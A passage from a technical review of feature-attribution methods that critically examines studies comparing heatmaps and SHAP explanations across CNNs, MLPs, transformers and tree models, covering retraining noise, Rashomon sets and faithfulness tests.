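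None of these scores measures how similar the MLP's heatmap is to the CNN's. Suppose the MLP relied mainly on Australia and the CNN mainly on Antarctica, and each heatmap correctly highlighted the region its network used. Both heatmaps would get high faithfulness scores but have almost nothing in common. "Similar faithfulness" means that the methods describe both networks about equally well, but the networks may still use different evidence. The study compares the heatmaps themselves only by eye.

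The faithfulness result also depends on the choice of measure. Bommer and colleagues tested the MLP in two ways. In the first, they altered the highest-scoring pixels first and recorded how often the predicted decade stayed the same. In the second, they altered random groups of pixels and checked whether the output fell more when the pixels' total score was higher. All nine methods beat random numbers on the first measure, but the four slope methods had negative scores on the second.

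For example, suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of temperature at one grid point, where the temperature is -1, one unit below average. Replacing that value with 0.5 raises the output by 3. The gradient of 2 is correct, but the second measure counts it as an error because a positive score is supposed to mean that replacing the value lowers the output. Gradient times input gives -2, which has the expected sign. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that slope methods are bound to look less faithful when a test measures contributions. They compared the two networks using only the first measure, so it is unclear whether the networks would also look similar on the second.

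The researchers chose the North Atlantic for the localization test. A patch of cooling there is a known feature of climate change, and earlier work had found that an MLP of this kind relied on the region. No method scored above 0.33 on either network, and the researchers suggest that they may have chosen the wrong size or place for the region. They still conclude, from a z-rule heatmap for the year 2068, that the MLP depends heavily on it. DeepSHAP gave parts of the region the opposite sign for the same network and map. The conclusion may be right, but it depends on choosing the z-rule over DeepSHAP.

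### When a method works on only one of the networks

*On the explainability of max-plus neural networks* (Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero, 2026) compares an MLP with a network that mostly takes maximums and minimums where an ordinary network adds, both trained to detect pneumonia in small chest X-rays. It shows heatmaps for four X-rays to which both networks gave the same label. The two networks' SHAP heatmaps differed, and so did their integrated gradients heatmaps. Enaieh and colleagues see this as a sign that the networks focus on different parts of the image, but heatmaps can also differ because the attribution method describes one network well and the other badly.

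Their perturbation test supports this reading for only one of the two methods. They greyed out pixels in order of importance and averaged the probability the network still gave its original prediction. A result near 0.8 means the explanation is useless, while one near 0.5 or below means it found pixels the prediction depends on. SHAP did well on both networks (0.504 on the MLP and 0.559 on the max-plus network). Integrated gradients did well on the MLP (0.402) but badly on the max-plus network (0.736), where most slopes are zero and the heatmap highlights too few pixels.

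The integrated gradients heatmaps may therefore differ mostly because of the method. The difference between the SHAP heatmaps is better evidence that the networks themselves differ, although only four images were compared, and only by eye. A similar check would help with the handwritten digits, where it was unclear whether the MLP used the empty background or LRP failed to trace relevance through batch normalization.

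### Measuring agreement across six image networks

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured how similar the heatmaps of different architectures are. Their networks predict how authentic people find an AI-generated picture, based on 1,367 pictures rated by 25 people. They started from six CNNs pretrained on large image collections: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, a ResNet trained without labels. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a small MLP on top of each to turn its features into a rating. They repeated this training ten times per network, with different starting weights and training pictures.

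| Method | Correlation between the ten versions of one network | Correlation between different architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.78 to 0.99 | Moderate, and much lower than within a network |
| LIME | 0.76 to 0.88 | Low; highest for the two VGG networks |
| Masking small squares | Not measured | Near zero, except 0.35 for the two VGG networks |

Re Depaolini and Hasson find that several networks predict human ratings of pictures but highlight different parts of them. They conclude that predicting the ratings well is weak evidence about which parts people respond to.

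However, the contrast between the two columns overstates the effect of architecture. The ten versions of a network share all their convolutional layers, and Grad-CAM builds its heatmaps from the last of these, so some of the agreement comes from the shared layers. The experiment also includes only one pretrained network per architecture, so it can't show how much heatmaps vary between separately trained networks of the same architecture. A second DenseNet161 trained from scratch might produce heatmaps that differ from the first one's almost as much as EfficientNetB3's do.

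The networks may also have made different predictions. Their correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, and Re Depaolini and Hasson compared heatmaps on all the test pictures, including any on which the networks disagreed. Some of the disagreement between heatmaps may accompany disagreement between the networks' predicted ratings. The masking heatmaps are also much more detailed than the Grad-CAM ones, which makes a high correlation harder to reach, but for some pictures the masking heatmaps of different networks still correlated above 0.5.

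Evidence that doesn't depend on heatmaps also indicates that some of the disagreement reflects real differences between networks. People's ratings of authenticity were closely related to their ratings of technical quality (a correlation of 0.84), so a network could predict authenticity well from quality alone. Re Depaolini and Hasson therefore removed the part of the ratings and predictions that quality could account for. After that, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the correlations for the other four networks were between 0.15 and 0.24. EfficientNetB3 was no better than VGG16 at predicting the ratings overall, but its predictions reflected something about authenticity that VGG16's did not.

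This matches the heatmaps, in which the VGG networks resembled each other and differed from the rest. Here, two architectures reached similar accuracy using different information, which an independent test confirmed. No such test explains why the heatmaps of the other four networks also differed from each other.

### How much of the image is enough?

Another way to compare networks is to find out how little of an image each one needs. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) does this for CNNs and transformers, using 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A transformer divides an image into patches, then uses a step called attention to calculate how much each patch should draw on the others.

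Jiang and colleagues divided each photograph into 49 squares and blurred all but a few. They searched for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of squares that preserve at least 90% of the probability the network gave to its original label, but no longer do so if any square is removed. An image can have several such sets. The researchers then removed squares from each set one at a time and counted how many of the smaller sets still preserved at least half of the original probability.

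| Network | Type | Sufficient sets per image | Squares per set | Smaller sets that preserve half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Older CNN | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | Older CNN | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN with design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | Transformer trained to imitate a CNN | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

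The last column differs most. When an older CNN loses part of a sufficient set, its confidence usually collapses. The confidence of Swin-T or ConvNeXt-T tends to decline gradually instead. Jiang and colleagues call the gradual pattern compositional, because the network combines many parts to make its prediction. They call the other pattern disjunctive, because the network needs only one of several small combinations, such as a bird's head or its wing.

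Some attribution methods show this difference in a heatmap and others don't. Let x₁ be 1 if the head is visible and x₂ be 1 if the wing is visible, with zero as the baseline for both. A disjunctive network might output the larger of the two, and a compositional one their average. Both output 1 when the whole bird is visible. Occlusion gives (0, 0) for the disjunctive network, since either part can replace the other, and (½, ½) for the compositional one. Shapley values are (½, ½) for both. Two networks can therefore have identical heatmaps even though they combine evidence differently.

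The difference had little to do with convolution or attention. Jiang and colleagues retrained versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, changing one design element at a time. Reducing the area that each unit takes in lowered the count in the last column by about 40%. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization then lowered the remaining count by almost 80%, from 3,090 to 673 for ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 for Swin-T. Layer normalization rescales all of a layer's features together, while batch normalization rescales each one separately. They suggest that batch normalization lets a few very active features dominate the prediction, and they found this pattern when they measured feature activity in versions of ConvNeXt-T.

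The training target mattered too. DeiT-S behaved like a typical transformer when it learned from labels, and much more like a CNN when it also learned to imitate one. Comparisons between a CNN and an MLP should therefore use the same normalization and the same kind of training in both. Otherwise, a difference that looks like an effect of convolution may come from the normalization or training.

In a second experiment, called cross-testing, Jiang and colleagues made a heatmap for one network and used it to reveal a blurred image to another, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. If the second network's confidence rises quickly, the pixels important to the first network's prediction are also useful to the second. Networks of the same type had the most similar results, but scores between different newer types were still around 0.8. A score of 0 is the second network's confidence in the fully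 blurred image, and 1 is its confidence in the intact one.

Heatmaps from older CNNs worked well for every type of network, but heatmaps from ConvNeXt worked significantly less well for the older CNNs. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older CNNs use fewer features, and that the newer networks probably use most of those features along with others. They stress that these results are averages. On many individual images, all the networks rely on similar features.

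Cross-testing can overestimate how much evidence two networks share, because it shows that certain pixels are enough for the second network but not that the network relies on them when it has the whole image. With seven or more sufficient sets of pixels per image, a network can often recognise an object from parts it would not otherwise need.

### Minimal sets of pixels

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) object that this method's sets of squares don't always produce the original label. The objection is correct but applies only to uncertain predictions. If a network gives a label a probability of 60%, a sufficient set preserves at least 54%, so no other label can be more probable. If the network starts at 40%, the set may preserve only 36%, and another label could be more probable.

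Kelly and colleagues looked for the smallest set of individual pixels that produces the original label when the rest of the image is blank. An exact search would take too long, so they used a program that approximates it. They tested 15 networks from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The sets covered about 5% of the image for EVA Giant, a transformer with around a billion parameters, and about 25% for the Inception networks, which are older CNNs.

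They then compared the pixel sets for the most accurate network from each family, using photographs that all five networks classified correctly. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. The average overlap between families ranged from 0.14, for EVA and Inception, to 0.30, for ConvNeXt and a standard vision transformer (ViT).

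The lowest value, 0.14, is partly a result of size. EVA Giant's sets cover 5.4% of the image on average, and Inception V4's cover 23%. The coefficient would be only about 0.38 if the smaller set always lay inside the larger one, and about 0.09 if the pixels were scattered at random. The observed value is therefore close to chance, even allowing for the size difference. For ConvNeXt and ViT, the corresponding figures are about 0.79 and 0.08, so their overlap of 0.30 is well above chance but far below the maximum.

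Low overlap is still weaker evidence than it seems, because Kelly and colleagues compared only the set that their program ranked highest for each network. Suppose two networks can both recognise a peacock from its head alone or its tail alone. If the program ranks the head first for one network and the tail first for the other, the overlap is zero, although the networks respond to the same evidence. Comparing all the sufficient sets would distinguish this case from one in which the second network can't recognise a peacock from its head.

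The study also cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size and training. The EVA and ConvNeXt networks were large and had been trained on more data before their final training on ImageNet. Set sizes also differed significantly within four of the five families. One large ViT needed 9.9% of the image, and an even larger one needed 15.6%. A network may also need more pixels simply because it performs poorly on images with blank surroundings, which were probably rare in its training data.

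Two networks can also use similar evidence and make different predictions. For a photograph of a home cinema, a ConvNeXt network and an EVA network had very similar minimal sets, but one labelled it "television" and the other "home theater".

### Models that give the same label

Most of these experiments compare networks that are about equally accurate overall, but Thackshanaramana compared models only on cases to which they gave the same label, using 24 tabular datasets. The main experiment used one linear model, a logistic regression, and four models made of decision trees. On average, all five gave the same label to 68.3% of the test cases. For each of these cases, Thackshanaramana computed SHAP scores for every model and compared the feature rankings of every pair of models.

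The rank correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, and below 0.3 in 18.0%. The comparisons covered ten pairs of models on each of 9,351 sets of matching predictions, but with 24 datasets and three repetitions, there were only 720 distinct pairs of trained models. The rate of substantial disagreement ranged from 12.3% on a dataset with four features to 61.4% on one with 856.

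Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model, or hypothesis class, is the main cause of disagreement. Two tree models had an average correlation of 0.676, but a tree model and the logistic regression had only 0.415. A plausible reason is that a linear model gives each feature a contribution that depends only on that feature's own value, whereas a tree model can make the effect of work experience depend on education. If the data contain such interactions, the two types of model have to divide the prediction among the features differently.

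However, models that agree on the label can still give different scores. If one model gives a loan applicant a 51% probability of default and another gives 99%, both label the applicant as high-risk. SHAP explains the score, so it explains a borderline result for the first model and an extreme one for the second. Some of the 35.4% may therefore reflect differences in what the models predicted. Comparing only cases with nearly equal probabilities would show how much.

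Thackshanaramana regards a further experiment as the study's central result. It compared XGBoost, one of the tree models, with the logistic regression on 20 datasets, training both on the same cases. Their average correlation was 0.369, and 61.9% of comparisons fell below the threshold. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana concludes that the whole difference comes from the type of model rather than from chance in training.

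But a correlation of exactly 1 suggests that the two XGBoost models were identical. With its default settings, which the main experiment used, XGBoost builds each tree from every row and column of the data, so changing the seed normally changes nothing. The experiment rules out chance as the reason for the gap between XGBoost and logistic regression, but it doesn't show that models of the same type generally agree. The main experiment, which is a better guide to that, found correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 among three closely related tree models, but only 0.59 to 0.61 between those models and random forest, which combines its trees differently.

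The attribution method may also account for part of the gap. The study used one SHAP algorithm for the tree models and another for the logistic regression. On five datasets, it also applied LIME to both types of model, and the gap between them shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana argues that LIME hides some of the differences because it fits a linear model to everything. That is reasonable, but the gap would also shrink if using two SHAP algorithms had caused some of it. Applying the same SHAP algorithm to both types of model would settle the question.

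The study's most consequential example uses the Adult dataset of census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Thackshanaramana took 200 people to whom XGBoost and logistic regression gave the same label. For 99.5% of them, the two models' lists of the three most important features differed in at least one feature. This is less striking than it looks, because two random choices of three from the dataset's 14 features would differ 99.7% of the time.

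XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while those of the logistic regression were years of education, sex and age. Someone checking for discrimination would see sex among the main factors in only one of the models. But XGBoost could still have used information about a person's sex without giving the "sex" feature a high score, because the relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife".

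A smaller experiment in the same study added MLPs, again on cases with matching labels.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two MLPs | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear model and MLP | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Tree model and MLP | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana reads this as confirmation that disagreement increases whenever the models are of different types. The increase is large for linear and tree models but small for MLPs. Replacing one of two MLPs with a completely different type of model lowers the average correlation by only 0.04, because most of the disagreement already exists between two MLPs. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the study's theory doesn't account for this and suggests that the cause is the randomness of training.

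The experiment did not include a CNN, but it shows that comparing a CNN with an MLP would require a baseline, the correlation between heatmaps from two MLPs trained on the same data. If that baseline were 0.55, a correlation of 0.5 between the CNN's and the MLP's heatmaps would mean a small effect of architecture, though without the baseline it might look like a large one.

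## How much disagreement comes from chance?

Heatmaps from two separately trained copies of one network differ because training is partly random. A difference between a CNN's heatmaps and an MLP's is therefore evidence about architecture only if it exceeds the differences among CNNs and among MLPs. Checking this requires training several networks of each kind and comparing the average heatmap similarity for pairs of CNNs, pairs of MLPs, and pairs with one of each.

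The last of these can be low even if architecture makes no difference to the average heatmap. Suppose two CNNs' heatmaps have an average correlation of 0.70, and two MLPs' heatmaps 0.55. If each heatmap is the average for its architecture plus independent random variation, the correlation between a CNN's heatmap and an MLP's is

ρ × √(0.70 × 0.55), or about 0.62ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the average CNN heatmap and the average MLP heatmap. An observed correlation of 0.60 would mean that the two averages are almost the same (ρ = 0.97). An observed correlation of 0.30 would mean that they differ a lot (ρ = 0.48).

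The test cases have to be the same for every network. In an experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 50 models trained with different random seeds gave an unstable order for 37% of feature pairs when each model had its own split into training and test data, and for 23% when all 50 used the same split. The paper attributes the gap to the changing test cases, but the training data changed too, so real differences between the models may explain part of it.

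*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compares the effect of retraining a network with that of changing its architecture, although both architectures are CNNs. Even two separately trained InceptionV3 networks had considerably different heatmaps with every method. Between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, Grad-CAM's heatmaps were the most similar and SmoothGrad's the least.

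### Retraining the same network

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks with the same architecture and data, varying only the random seed, the order of the training images, or the rate of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two such networks a SHAP explanation came from. They define the consistency of the explanations as 1 - 2|*a* - 0.5|, where *a* is the classifier's accuracy. Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

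| Model | Task | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Handwritten digits | 98.1% | 0.07 |
| CNN with two convolutional layers | Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |

The support vector machine is not a neural network. Its training problem has a single best solution, which leaves little room for chance.

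A consistency near zero means that the classifier can easily tell the explanations apart, which is possible even when they differ only slightly. If one network always gave a certain pixel a score of 0.001 and another always gave it 0.002, the classifier could tell them apart every time, even if all their other scores were identical. The measure also can't show whether a difference in architecture increases disagreement, because the classifier could already tell two retrained CNNs apart about 97% of the time and could hardly do better with a CNN and an MLP.

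Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured the size of the differences. They trained 30 copies each of several CNNs and averaged the 30 heatmaps for each image. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the size of this average heatmap divided by the size of the typical deviation from it. A ratio of *s* corresponds to a similarity of roughly *s*²/(1 + *s*²) between the heatmaps of two single networks, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. These are the results for ResNet18 on photographs in ten classes:

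| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied similarity of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Across three CNNs and two datasets, SHAP always had the lowest ratio, and only Grad-CAM's exceeded 1. Woerl and colleagues don't conclude that SHAP is a bad method. A method that closely tracks what each network uses should also show more of the differences between networks.

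Grad-CAM's advantage comes partly from the fact that its scores, in its standard form, can't be negative. They therefore don't cancel out when averaged, whereas gradients can be negative and do. Random heatmaps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.73, higher than Grad-CAM's on four of the six combinations of network and dataset. A second measure, based on visual structure, ranked the methods similarly on four images, so the lack of negative scores may not explain the whole advantage.

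The starting weights account for only part of the variation. When all copies of ResNet18 started from the same weights, the ratio for gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but the heatmaps still highlighted different places. In small CNNs trained on pictures of clothing, wider layers raised the ratio, while extra layers and non-linear functions lowered it. A deep CNN and a shallow MLP could therefore have very different amounts of random variation, so the control needs to include retrained copies of both.

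Averaging over networks removes most of this variation. The noise falls by a factor of the square root of the number of networks, so averaging 30 raises the ratio about 5.5-fold and averaging 50 about 7-fold. For ResNet18's gradients, 30 networks would raise it from 0.59 to about 3.2. Woerl and colleagues note that averaging doesn't remove the influence of architecture or training settings. This is a drawback for them because they want to learn about the data, but it would help in comparing 30 CNNs with 30 MLPs. However, the average heatmap doesn't explain the prediction of any particular network.

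### Models that are about equally good

Different seeds are only one way to get different models that perform about equally well. The set of all such models is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a tolerance ε, it contains every model *f* of a given kind whose loss L(*f*) satisfies

L(*f*) ≤ L* + ε

where L* is the lowest loss that any model of that kind achieves. Nobody can list all the neural networks in such a set, so researchers train many and keep those that come close to the best.

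*Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) shows that even a small tolerance can allow contradictory explanations of linear models. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1, is unrelated to the other features, and has a weight of 0.05 in the best model. Changing the weight by δ raises the mean squared error by δ², so a tolerance of 0.01 allows any weight from -0.05 to 0.15. The feature counts for an applicant in some of these models and against the same applicant in others. If the feature has a correlation of 0.9 with another feature, whose weight can compensate, the range widens to about -0.18 to 0.28. With perfect correlation, as with the two thermometers, any weight is possible.

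Brunet and colleagues then compared two groups of models on each of three credit and insurance datasets. One group was the best 3% of 1,224 models from a search that included logistic regressions, MLPs and residual networks for tables. The other was 100 models with the best configuration, trained on the same data with different seeds. For 1,000 people, they compared the three largest Shapley values between every pair of models in a group. They used the same random samples to explain every model, so the explainer's sampling didn't add to the differences.

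| Dataset | Different top three: seeds only | Different top three: best 3% | Contradiction: seeds only | Contradiction: best 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Safe Driver | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

Two top-three lists count as different if they contain different features or if a shared feature has different signs. A contradiction occurs when a feature in either list raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other.

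Chance can explain more of the disagreement on some measures than on others. Changing only the seed produces different top threes more than half as often as choosing among the best models does. Contradictions are much rarer when only the seed changes, so most of them come from other differences between the models. Those differences may include more than the type of model, because the models in the search also had different settings and trained on different parts of the data. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations across several datasets, models and attribution methods, and also found that the choice of measure matters.

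On two of the three datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much the models disagreed about a prediction and how well their explanations agreed (correlations between -0.17 and 0.23). On the third, Give Me Some Credit, the explanations agreed less where the predictions were uncertain (-0.34 to -0.58), but the relationship was too weak to serve as a reliable warning.

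Explanations from different training runs may also fall into distinct groups, which an average would hide. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, trained 200 MLPs on each of five splits of the Adult census data and averaged each network's SHAP explanations over people whose predicted probability was close to 50%. In every split, a clustering algorithm divided the networks' explanations into two groups, with roughly 34% to 41% of the networks in the smaller one. Accuracy was about 85% throughout. On a breast cancer dataset, all the explanations formed one group.

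Two of the Adult networks, one from each group, gave the same person a probability of 0.500, differing by only 0.0001. Capital gains counted strongly against a high income in one explanation and only weakly in the other. This example avoids a weakness of Thackshanaramana's comparisons, in which two models could give the same label but very different probabilities.

The evidence that the two groups are separate is weaker, because the algorithm can cut one continuous spread of explanations in half. Bensmail accepted a division if its silhouette score, which approaches 1 for well-separated groups, was high enough. The scores were between 0.41 and 0.57, lower than the score of about 0.63 for points spread evenly along a line and cut in the middle. The same procedure also divided logistic regressions into two groups, even though their explanations changed smoothly as Bensmail varied one training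 setting.

If separate groups do exist, averaging explanations across them can produce what Bensmail calls a ghost explanation, which fits none of the networks. Suppose half of the retrained networks use only the left thermometer and half use only the right. The average gives each thermometer half the credit, although no network uses both.

### Rerunning the explanation

Bensmail argues that SHAP can't be the source of the variation because it always gives the same scores for a fixed model. This is true only if SHAP's random choices are fixed too. The software fills in missing features from a background sample, often 100 rows of the data, and a different sample can change the scores.

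*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations vary by chance by explaining each of a model's predictions five times, with a new background sample each time. For a transformer trained on Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The dataset has only ten features, and the software's budget was large enough to cover all 1,024 combinations of them, so the background sample is the likely cause. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that was most important on average came first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

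A feature ranking can change even when the scores behind it barely do. If two features contribute 0.051 and 0.050, a change of 0.002 in either can reverse their order. Hwang and colleagues found that the distances between the raw scores were small even where the rankings changed a lot. The change in ranking still matters to a loan applicant who is told only the most important feature. Some of the model's most confident predictions also had unstable rankings.

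Hwang and colleagues also varied the training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On datasets with 392 and 988 rows, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP, but on datasets with about 45,000 rows it generally caused less. This is possibly because more data constrain what the model learns more tightly, while a random background sample of 100 rows varies just as much. Someone who compares a CNN with an MLP and draws a new background for each could therefore mistake sampling noise for an effect of architecture.

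Repeatable explanations can still be inaccurate. Replacing the random background with 100 cluster centres made SHAP's results much more stable from run to run. But on Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations had substantially different top three features from explanations that used all the training data as background. The cluster centres amount to a different baseline, so the scores consistently measure something slightly different.

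Other settings are not random but are often chosen arbitrarily. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied such settings for several methods while keeping four image classifiers fixed. They used 1,735 photographs that all four classified correctly, and made two pictures of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, occlusion with patches of 29 pixels or less produced a blank heatmap, because covering a small part of the ball hardly changed the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches made the highlighted area bigger than the ball.

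For photographs, changing the patch size from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 barely altered the heatmaps, but their scores for locating the object varied by about 10%. In LIME, the average score across the whole dataset on one measure of explanation quality varied 130 times as much with the number of image patches as with the random seed. This comparison understates the seed's effect on a single explanation, because random changes largely cancel out over many images. Bansal and colleagues found that individual LIME heatmaps often changed with the seed.

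Changing an attribution method's settings can also make heatmaps from different networks more similar. Two of the classifiers were versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one trained to ignore small changes to pixels. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages, the ordinary network's heatmaps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the other network's plain gradients, although neither network had changed. Smoothing might likewise make a CNN and an MLP appear more alike than they are.

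### Different predictions and different grounds

Retrained networks can give an input different labels, or the same label for different reasons. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) call these predictive multiplicity and decision-basis multiplicity in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. Measures of instability that don't separate the two can count a changed prediction as a changed reason. To measure decision-basis multiplicity, they compare attributions only between networks that give the input the same label.

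They trained groups of 100 networks in which only one source of chance varied: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or the random choices in dropout. In a fourth group, all three varied. They used MLPs for three tabular datasets and ResNet-20, a CNN, for two sets of small images. From each group they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen tolerance of the best.

For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, at least two of these nearly equal networks gave different labels. A photograph counts even if only one network among as many as 100 gives a different label. The networks were about 86% to 87% accurate, so two typical ones could disagree on at most 28% of the photographs.

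On the tabular data, varying the starting weights produced the most disagreement about labels and generally the least overlap between the networks' most important features. It also left the fewest networks close to the best accuracy. Varying the order of examples or dropout left more networks close to the best accuracy, and those networks agreed more. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ. Watson and colleagues had found little difference between sources of chance, perhaps because most of their consistency scores were already close to zero.

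Apicella and colleagues warn that a low overlap between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two networks work by different mechanisms. One reason is that LRP, one of their four methods, lacks implementation invariance, so it can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Networks with different mechanisms can also have the same attributions, as in the example of the bird's head and wing, where two different mechanisms had the same Shapley values.

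On the images, the source of chance made less difference to the explanations. Apicella and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that CNNs may learn similar visual features in every run. They also suggest that accidental overlap is more likely on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, while the top 10% of a table's features contains only a few. But two random selections of 10% share a tenth of their members on average, regardless of how many values there are.

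The experiment can't show whether architecture is the reason, because the MLPs and the CNN never trained on the same data. Apicella and colleagues call for a controlled study that trains different architectures on common datasets.

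## Can a test show which explanation is faithful?

There is usually no known correct explanation to test against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which features mattered to a network would not need to estimate their importance. Anyone with access to the network can read its weights, but there may be millions of them, and turning them into a score for each pixel is what the methods being tested are meant to do.

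Researchers therefore test for consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have. Most of the dispute is about whether those consequences really follow.

### Altering the input

A perturbation test alters the features that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes. The most common version removes features one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the output as a deletion curve. The faster the curve falls, the better the explanation does on the test. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a faster rise is better.

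"Removing" a feature means replacing its value with another, and the choice of replacement can decide which method wins. In the earlier example, g = ReLU(x₁) - ReLU(x₁ - 1) + 0.5x₂ at (2, 1), integrated gradients ranks x₁ first and the plain gradient ranks x₂ first. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, while setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 0.5, so a test that uses zero as the replacement favors integrated gradients. A researcher might instead use each feature's average in the data, which could be 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Setting x₁ to 1 doesn't change the output, so that test would favor the plain gradient.

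| Replacement values | Removed first | Output at the start | After one removal | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₁ (integrated gradients) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ (gradient) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | x₁ (integrated gradients) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| (1, 0) | x₂ (gradient) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Integrated gradients scores better when the test replaces features with zeros, and the gradient scores better when it replaces them with averages. Neither replacement is a mistake. Integrated gradients would also rank x₂ first if it used (1, 0) as its baseline, so the test partly measures whether the explanation shares its reference point.

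Other perturbation tests use the size of the scores as well as their order. Faithfulness correlation replaces many random groups of features, all of the same size, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of each group's scores. Explanation infidelity is the average, over random changes I to the input, of

[φ·I - (f(x) - f(x - I))]²

where φ is the list of scores. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, place both measures in one family, because both check whether the scores match the observed changes in output. But infidelity multiplies each score by the size of the change, which makes sense for a slope, while faithfulness correlation uses the score as it stands, which makes sense for a contribution.

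In the investor's linear model, removing one investment at a time lowers the prediction by exactly that investment's contribution. The contributions therefore have a faithfulness correlation of 1, while the slopes have a correlation of -1 because they rank the two investments in the opposite order. The slopes have an infidelity of zero, while the contributions have a very large one. Both explanations are correct, but each fails one of the tests. The two faithfulness measures in the temperature-map study conflicted for a similar reason.

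For almost any test of this kind, some explanation method wins by construction, because it picks the scores that minimise the test's error. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) derives the winning method for squared errors. If the test adds random noise to the input, the winner is a form of LIME, which becomes the gradient as the noise approaches zero. If the test switches features on and off with suitable weights, the winner is SHAP. This agrees with Han and colleagues' results on the life-expectancy data.

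### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues raise a different objection. A photograph with grey holes in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the network's output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to label the photographs was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

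A smaller experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows how removing features without retraining the model can make a bad ranking look good. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features on top. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12 useless features (75% of the total) and started on the informative ones.

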